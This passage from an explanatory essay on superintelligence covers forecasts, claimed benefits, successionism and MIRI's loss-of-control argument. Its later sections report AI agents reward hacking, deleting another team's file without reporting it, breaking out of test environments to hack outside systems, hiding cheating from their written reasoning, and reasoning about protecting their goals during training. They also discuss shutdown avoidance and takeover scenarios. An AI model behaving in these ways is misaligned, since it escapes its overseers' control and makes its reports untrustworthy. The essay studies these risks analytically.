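Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would count as superintelligence in Morris and colleagues' grid, though not necessarily by the higher standard of outperforming large groups of experts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their forecasts after the report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

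Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters were reacting to the same report. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, much of the reason for the new dates disappears. Still, the August forecasters already took an intelligence explosion seriously, and even they had underestimated what was happening inside a leading company. Readers should probably treat arrival before 2030 as a serious possibility but give little weight to any particular month.

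### Other routes to superintelligence

Recursive improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. AI could also get there by scaling up compute with broadly the same methods, or through a basic change of method. The fourth route is a very large group of agents whose combined ability exceeds that of any human organisation, much like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Several of these could happen at once. For example, cheaper compute would allow bigger training runs and more agents, which could then look for new methods.

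Scaling is the easiest advantage to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, as hardware gets cheaper, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute ten billion times, enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for every copy running now, which is more than the number of people alive. But spending can't grow that fast indefinitely, and companies may use much of the extra compute to run larger models instead of more copies.

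It is less certain how much more intelligent the models themselves would become. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year. Progress would then be steady rather than explosive, but it would still take AI far beyond human level if it continued long enough.

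## What do those who want to build superintelligence expect to gain?

By the end of 2025 at least four companies had publicly made superintelligence their aim. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, describes itself as a lab with "one goal and one product" and promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that". In June he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's aim on 30 July in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*.

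Alibaba made its declaration on 24 September 2025, in a speech by its chief executive, Eddie Wu (English text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, 2025). Wu called AGI a new beginning and said AI would move on towards superintelligence. afraw, who watched the speech, considered it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea (*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, 2025). Such announcements also help to attract money, staff and customers, and Wu used the same speech to advertise Alibaba's cloud service and a 380-billion-yuan investment plan.

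These companies say superintelligence would bring scientific and medical progress, material abundance and more power for individuals. Other supporters hope for protection from pandemics and war, and a few thinkers believe that machine minds would be worthy heirs even if they replaced humans. These arguments depend on different assumptions, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Scientific and medical progress

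Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the most detailed medical forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes about "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

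Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing. He argues that more talent should produce more of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

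Amodei expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. Some of these forecasts exceed what a century of progress at past rates would achieve. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. The lifespan forecast is weaker still because it extrapolates from the near-doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century, which, as Amodei acknowledges, came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood.

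Amodei also lists what limits the return on intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits apply to biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and greater intelligence can't make a mouse age faster. Measurements are plentiful but noisy, so researchers often can't separate the effect they care about from thousands of others. Because of these delays, he doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, and expects progress to become about ten times as fast instead.

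Whether even a tenfold speed-up is realistic depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. If each takes three years and needs the previous one's result, only three can be finished in a decade.

Clinical trials are the clearest case. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists a first trial, which tests safety, as taking several months, a second as taking up to two years and a third as taking one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first trial, 33% of those pass the second and 25–30% of those pass the third, so only 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three. An AI that chose better drugs could raise those percentages greatly without making any trial shorter.

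Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports him, since weaker effects take more patients to detect. Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts this to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group. If the drug cuts the death rate to 5%, they need only about 75. He also points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is achievable.

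A small trial can show that a drug works but gives little information about its safety. If none of 75 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. Even when a drug has a large effect, researchers still have to wait for results in diseases that develop over decades, which include most diseases of old age.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug by October 2026. Zasocitinib, a treatment for psoriasis, was nearest to approval, and the FDA was due to decide on it in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. One earlier candidate had failed in its second round of trials, and another company had dropped its drug during the first. Newer companies are at an earlier stage. *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks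 $311M in venture funding* (Gwendolyn Wu, 2026) describes one that uses AI to search plants and microbes for drugs and has three candidates in human testing.

This record is only weak evidence against Amodei. His estimate of 5 to 10 years starts when powerful AI arrives, which he thought might happen as early as 2026, and the drugs now in trials came from much weaker tools. The CRISPR-like enzyme system that Claude agents found in 2026 is a more relevant test. It may be the kind of discovery he has in mind, but its function was unknown when Anthropic announced it, as CRISPR's was in the 1980s. If AI turns the new system into a useful tool within two or three years, his estimate will look much more reasonable.

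For now, a tenfold speed-up in discoveries is easier to believe than a tenfold speed-up in treatments that patients can use. Even a threefold speed-up in treatments would save very many lives, which is why supporters count the deaths that a delay would allow among the harms of caution.

### Material abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman argues that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and he expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that year's results in mathematics clearly fulfilled this forecast.

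AI that lowers the cost of thinking won't make houses or food cheap unless machines also do the physical work. Altman imagines companies building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mining minerals, driving trucks and running factories to make more robots. If their number doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years.

To grow like this, robots would have to do every job in the supply chain. A fleet that can do everything except repair mining equipment has to wait for human mechanics, however many robots it contains. Language models are still unreliable at controlling even simulated robots, so robots that can run a whole supply chain are probably some way off.

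Some things would still be scarce. Altman predicts in another 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, that many goods will become much cheaper while land and luxury goods may become much more expensive. For example, robots might halve the cost of building a flat in central London, but buyers could spend the savings outbidding each other for the site.

The more serious objection is about who would own the abundance. Most people live on wages, and a machine that makes goods almost free can also make their labour almost worthless. Altman accepts that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and suggests giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compares Altman's with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to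 eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether the labour market will recover without new policies. They also differ over values, including how much instability they would accept for a better average outcome.

Amodei is hopeful but "not confident" that AI can bring poor countries unprecedented growth, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than laboratory problems are. He puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Even at 10% growth a year, close to China's rate in its fastest decades, sub-Saharan Africa would need 38 years to reach the present American level.

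Altman says these gains depend on first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that things will turn out well when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

### Protection from pandemics and war

In 1965, Good linked human survival to the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and some supporters still see superintelligence as a defence against other dangers, such as pandemics. Amodei thinks mRNA technology points towards "vaccines for anything", and an AI that monitored hospital records around the world might notice an outbreak weeks before doctors did.

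AI would have to speed up testing and production, not just design, to make vaccines available much sooner. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, but testing and production then took most of the year.

AI would also have to help defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to identify it, make billions of doses of a vaccine and persuade people to take it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys predictions about advanced AI, including new bioweapons and cyberattacks that could disable a country's ability to retaliate. Defenders have some advantages, such as larger budgets and earlier access to the best models, but they would have to keep those advantages.

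The argument is weaker when applied to war. Amodei himself sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict and would probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it to secure military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

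Others hold what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, that the first country to build superintelligence could easily disarm all its rivals and keep its lead indefinitely. They often add that a rival will build it if they don't. A single dominant power might well end war between major states, but everyone else would have to live under its rule. The attempt to gain that dominance could also start such a war, because a country that expected to lose its defences soon would have a strong reason to attack before it did.

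### Power for individuals

In his letter for Meta, Zuckerberg puts personal freedom above abundance. He argues that societies have progressed because people pursued their own aims, and that technology has steadily given them more time to do so. Two hundred years ago, he writes, 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that knows their goals and helps achieve them. He says unnamed rivals would instead automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity on "a dole of its output".

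The idea is attractive, especially for people who can't afford expert help. A tenant facing eviction could have advice as good as the landlord's, and a patient with a rare disease could get specialist advice based on every paper about it. The benefit would depend heavily on how much computing power each person gets, though, because the landlord could also have a superintelligence, and more computing power could make its advice better than the tenant's.

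Altman writes that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, that would take eight billion H100 chips per person. Those chips would draw 5.6 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity output of about 3.5 terawatts. If the energy needed for a given task fell fourfold a year until 2035, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for cost, each person would still need about 21 megawatts, enough for roughly 18,000 American homes. Eddie Wu makes a more modest forecast that each person might have the equivalent of 100 chips working for them, which would take less than a watt at the same rate of improvement.

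Altman wrote in September 2025 that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that a shortage would force a choice between the two. Whoever owned the data centres would probably make that choice. Personal superintelligence would then give people a lot of help, but a company or government could change the terms.

Forrester's *Meta*, a commentary on the letter, argues that companies are already using AI to replace people. It cites a 2025 survey in which 43% of those in charge of AI at their firms measured its success by improved productivity. This is weak evidence, since AI can also improve productivity by helping workers. But the worry is reasonable, because an employer who can use a superintelligence directly may see no reason to hire a person who has one.

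Giving everyone a superintelligence also conflicts with the hope that superintelligence will protect people, because an assistant that will do anything for its user will help terrorists too. A company can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and Zuckerberg says Meta will be careful about which models it releases openly. Each restriction makes the assistant safer but gives the company more control over what people can do with it.

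### Machines as successors

The arguments above assume that people stay in control of superintelligence, or at least that it keeps serving them. Successionists don't need that assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, carrying on its culture without its biology. In *Robot* (1999) he advised people to give these machines every advantage and to bow out once they could no longer contribute. Such machines could live on other planets and survive for millions of years, which human bodies are poorly suited to do.

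Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), defended a similar view in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*. He gave a short argument for it in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority decides what humanity does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

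Sutton concludes that control will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thinks people can choose to see these machines as their offspring and take pride in them, as parents do in children who surpass them.

Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. The fourth step is a problem for anyone who hopes for worthy heirs, because it selects the machines best at gaining power. A machine could win that competition while caring about nothing that people value, such as friendship, music or curiosity. It might also have no experiences. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a future of astonishing technology with nobody to enjoy it, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. People have no way to tell whether a successor is conscious or what it values, so they couldn't know that it was worthy.

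More evidence about AI may not settle this dispute. Koçak and colleagues compared the optimist Yann LeCun with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy and found that both treat human extinction as unacceptable and differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. A successionist may not consider extinction unacceptable, and could agree with Yampolskiy that people will lose control of superintelligence but still want to build it.

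Successionists can reply that every generation gives way to the next and that nobody thinks this makes having children wrong. But parents normally live out their lives, and their children don't take away everyone else's future. Even if machines were better than people in every way, it would not follow that a few companies may decide for everyone that people should be replaced.

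## Why do critics expect humans to lose control of it?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could direct a superintelligence, and that one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Most people who want superintelligence expect its owners or users to be able to direct it. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for about two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same argument more briefly.

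Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. People could survive this, perhaps for a long time, but MIRI expects extinction to follow quickly. The argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is within reach of present methods.
2. Training doesn't give developers precise control over an AI's goals, so a superintelligence will probably have goals that nobody intended.
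3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so the AI will try to gain resources and stop people from interfering.
4. A system far more capable than people would succeed.

The first step relies mostly on the advantages of digital minds and on AI's growing role in AI research. The other three steps are specific to the argument about control.

### Goals that nobody chose

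MIRI says an AI has a goal if it keeps acting in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it wants anything as a person does. Stockfish, the top chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it finds another plan when an opponent blocks the first. MIRI thinks any system that can finish long, complicated projects has to behave like this, because something always goes wrong and a system that gave up each time would never finish. AI companies are building such systems because they are useful.

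The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system therefore might not work out for itself what is worth doing. A brilliant chemist can work on vaccines or on nerve gas, and a better understanding of chemistry won't change the choice. The thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, so MIRI also needs a claim about how training works.

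Critics argue that developers "grow" AI systems rather than design them. Developers choose a training process, but nobody can read the resulting parameters as a list of goals. This creates two problems. The first, outer alignment, is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. The second, inner alignment, is getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, because a wise choice of goal is no help if training produces a different one.

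MIRI's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people did not come to care about that directly. They acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nutritious food before junk food existed. An AI trained to play the video game CoinRun is a more direct example. During training, the coin that ended each level was always at the far right. When researchers later moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played skilfully, but it had learned a different goal from the one its developers thought they were rewarding, and its behaviour in training could not have revealed this.

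A language model has an advantage over the CoinRun player because it has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want. If asked whether a cleaning robot should throw out the family photographs, it will answer no. MIRI replies that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. That is true, but a model that already understands the intended goal may be much easier to train to pursue it than one that has to learn the goal from rewards.

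### Self-preservation without an instinct

The third step of the argument uses instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. The researcher Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose job is to clean a factory. It is more likely to succeed if it can collect the supplies it needs, and if nobody switches it off or gives it a different job. A very capable cleaner might therefore try to stop people from doing either.

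Yann LeCun disagrees. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI, which did not evolve, doesn't have them unless someone builds them in. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence leads to ambition, but it doesn't answer instrumental convergence. The factory cleaner can't achieve its goal while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct.

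LeCun's position is stronger if developers can also limit an AI's goals. An assistant that books a flight and then stops has little use for extra resources. Developers could also reward an AI for shutting down when told to, so that obeying would be part of its goal rather than an obstacle to it. But they would have to instill these limits reliably, which is the inner alignment problem again. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and MIRI is therefore about how precisely training can shape goals.

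### How well supported is each step?

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine the book's argument with a method from safety engineering. Before a company runs a dangerous system, it may have to write a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Barrett and colleagues wrote the reverse, a case that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. They divided it into four sub-claims and put both unintended goals and power-seeking under "unaligned".

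| Sub-claim | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable: current techniques lead to superintelligence | Test scores have risen with more compute and data | The trend may not continue all the way |
| Unaligned: the system's goals don't protect human survival | Nobody can inspect or list all of a trained system's goals; experiments such as CoinRun | The experiments used narrow systems, and applying them to language models is contested |
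| Overpowers: it defeats human oversight | Studies of how an AI could use hacking, money and human helpers | Much of this work is outside the academic literature |
| Irreversible: there is no second chance | A capable system would have reason to hide its goals until it could win | Nobody can test this on a system that doesn't exist |

Barrett and colleagues were testing their method and did not rank the sub-claims, but their assessments suggest an order. The best-supported sub-claim is that developers can't inspect a system's goals, which hardly anyone in the field disputes. They also accept, as "true enough" simplifications, that AI trained by reinforcement learning seeks power and that a misaligned AI would hide this from people until it was confident of winning. Their judgement about power-seeking seems generous, since today's models mostly finish their tasks without trying to gain power.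 Barrett and colleagues are less sure that ability will keep growing with compute all the way to superintelligence, though the results of 2026 make this more plausible.

The claim that a superintelligence would overpower humanity has weaker support, because the evidence is mainly analogies and imagined attacks. The book's policy argument has the weakest support. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues "far less fully" that an international treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now.

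MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The catastrophe follows only if all four sub-claims are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.9^4, or about 66%. To get above 90% overall, the four probabilities would have to average more than 97%, which is very high for claims that depend so much on analogy. But someone who gave each claim only 70% would still get 24%, a risk of death that few people would accept.

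### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The best evidence about unintended goals comes from AI agents that cheat. Developers train agents partly by scoring their work, and an agent can sometimes get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models did this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

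| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best and worst results differ by a factor of almost 80, so what developers do in training seems to matter a great deal. The two models with the best results are also among the most capable in the world, which counts against a simple rule that AI behaves worse as it gets smarter. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear link between ability and cheating in its tests of hacking skills.

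All five models in those tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

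A more serious case followed in July 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked the agents to break into another company. They did it because it would help with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But looking for the answers to one test falls short of seeking lasting power.

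Even a low rate of cheating matters when many agents work together. If 950 agents, the number Anthropic used in its DNA search, each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, about eight would cheat on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 2,000. Others might then copy them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

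InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The finding supports MIRI's second step better than the cheating rates do, because it suggests that training can change how a model behaves well beyond the tasks it was trained on.

### Hidden reasoning

Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but a training run at Google shows how this safeguard can fail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

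During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while its use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

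The model could have done this without intending to deceive anyone, because training penalised certain words and the model learned to use them less. This is still a problem for oversight, since a developer could cause it by accident. Google says this is one reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Asking a model directly doesn't work reliably either. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

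The safety lab Apollo Research (October 2026) describes a different kind of warning sign in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape future models. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that understands this could choose its behaviour to protect its present goals. For example, a model that values honesty but expects a grader to reward flattery might flatter in a way intended to leave its honesty intact.

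GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. Of these findings, this is the closest to MIRI's third step, in which an AI resists changes to its goals. The evidence is limited, because the behaviour was rare and Apollo could read about it in the model's own reasoning. A model that had learned not to write such thoughts down, like the one in Google's training run, would be harder to catch.

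Other tests have been more reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests designed to encourage sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### From today's models to far stronger ones

These results show that training often produces behavior nobody wanted and that developers can miss it, but they don't show that today's models have lasting goals of their own. An agent that deletes a file to finish a job, for example, has no evident plan beyond that job.

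Behavioural tests also can't show how a superintelligence would behave, even if the cheating rate fell to zero. A model may stop cheating because it has better goals or because it has become better at recognising tests, and its behaviour doesn't always reveal which. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game. A system with no chance of taking over might cooperate for that reason alone.

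When readers debated *The Problem* on LessWrong, one defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from infancy. The keepers can learn from the dragon while it is young and harmless, but they still have to be right the first time about the adult, which can burn down the city. Slower growth doesn't change this. The defender then supposed that 24 things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If 12 of them give early signs and the keepers think of another six in advance, six remain that nobody has prepared for.

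A critic replied that a new situation isn't always different in ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Someone who expects safety methods to fail has to explain which difference would cause that. The critic accepted that one difference is dangerous: an AI might be working against its developers and waiting for its chance. But if developers can prevent that while models are still weak, it is not obvious why the same methods should stop working just when a takeover becomes possible.

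The critic also thought the speed of progress matters more than MIRI acknowledges. If AI spent three years about as capable as people but not far beyond them, researchers could study those systems and use them for safety work, which the critic thought would make a takeover about a third as likely. This is a reasonable hope, but METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which makes such a long interval less likely. The companies would also have to spend the time on safety instead of building the next model.

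### Would a superintelligence win?

MIRI describes a superintelligence as, at minimum, like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do almost 200 years of thinking every week. A single language model today writes perhaps 20 times as fast as a person, and thinking is only part of research, so the 10,000 figure is far from established. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow such a nation down, but expects it to need fewer of them and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested quickly.

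An AI might do great damage without any new science, by breaking into computers, stealing money and paying people to act for it. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and to prepare several attacks, only one of which would have to work.

LeCun expects people to have powerful AI on their side as well. In Koçak and colleagues' analysis of podcast arguments, he predicts that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AIs, as spam filters block junk mail. He adds that new techniques spread quickly through the industry, so no single system would keep a decisive lead. This is a good answer to one rogue system among many trustworthy ones. It is less convincing if the defending systems were trained in similar ways and share hidden flaws, and Vaid's experiments suggest that bad conduct can spread between systems.

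A superintelligence that won a conflict with humanity would not necessarily cause human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that each stage of a catastrophe needs its own evidence, including how a failure starts, how it spreads and why survivors could never recover. Research on power grids, for example, shows that small failures can spread widely, but not that humanity couldn't rebuild afterwards. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would keep using the planet for its own purposes. If its machines kept multiplying, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Nothing in physics obviously rules this out, but it is a theoretical prediction, and no one has observed anything like it.

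### Could a hostile system have reasons to spare people?

Thompson, an economist, accepts most of MIRI's premises but doubts its conclusion. In his model, a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. If buying is worth 5 to the AI, stealing is worth 10, and stealing followed by punishment is worth −5, it will buy the zinc when it expects punishment. People will punish the AI only if doing so harms them less than accepting the theft, so a severe punishment is necessary but not enough to deter it.

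Thompson then considers cases where humanity has progressively less power. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less so that people don't leave. If there is only one AI and no escape, it may still behave like a long-lived dictator who taxes people instead of ruining them.

That case depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take all 100 once, after which production stops, or take 40 every year. If it values each year's income at a fraction d of the previous year's, the yearly 40 is worth 40 / (1 − d) in total. At d = 0.9 that comes to 400, so the AI spares people. If d is below 0.6, the total is less than 100, so it does better by taking everything at once. Even then, Thompson argues, people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid in advance.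 He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't persuade to think about the future.

The model's weakness is its assumption that the AI gains by keeping people at work. MIRI makes the same objection to a related argument based on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with others. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. If the AI in the example above could use the same land, metals and energy to run machines that produced 1,000 units a year, it would do better to replace people. A patient AI would be more likely to replace them, because it would be more willing to spend years building the machines.

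Some kinds of human work would probably lose their value before others. AI already does some scientific work very cheaply, but robots still struggle with many physical jobs. An AI might need human miners and electricians for years after it no longer needed human scientists. Thompson's argument therefore gives some reason to expect restraint at first, but much less reason to expect it to last.

### What experts estimate

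No one has built a superintelligence, so experts can't calculate the risk from past cases, and their estimates are informed opinions. In the largest recent survey, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their mean estimate, published in September 2026, was an 18% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. They answered in late 2024, before the mathematics results of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and METR's report.

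A few high answers can raise a mean well above the typical answer. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14%. In the organisation's 2023 survey, the mean estimate for this outcome was about 16% and the median was 5%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Publishing papers on AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

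Individual researchers have given much higher risk estimates and more urgent warnings. *AISN #81*, from the Center for AI Safety (September 2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia (November 2026). *The Problem* also quotes older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence.

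| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction | Without an aggressive policy response | Above 90% |
| Leike (2023) | Extinction-level catastrophe | None given | 10–90% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Within 20 years | 10% |
| AI Impacts survey (answers from 2024) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | 18% (mean) |
| Hubinger (2026) | Extinction | Within 10 years | Above 10% |
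| Christiano (2026) | AI takeover | Within 3 years | "High" |

These figures measure different things. A takeover might leave people alive, and a 10% risk over ten years is more alarming than the same risk over a century. MIRI's estimate also assumes that governments fail to act. Someone who expects them to act could agree with MIRI about the technology and still give a much lower figure.

Hinton said he would tell governments the risk was 10%, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought it was more than 50%. An expert's estimate can therefore vary widely depending on how much weight he gives to colleagues who disagree with him. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today but disagree about whether people could recover from its failures. Better measurements of cheating will help with the first of MIRI's doubts, whether training produces the intended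 goals, but they can't settle whether people could recover from a mistake with a much stronger system.

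## Would an obedient superintelligence still be a danger?

If developers solve the alignment problem and a superintelligence does exactly what its owners tell it to, nobody has to fear a machine with goals of its own, but the owners' goals matter far more than before. Many Americans already worry more about the people who use AI than about AI acting alone. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% are concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but they are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

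### Rulers who no longer need people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. They point out that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

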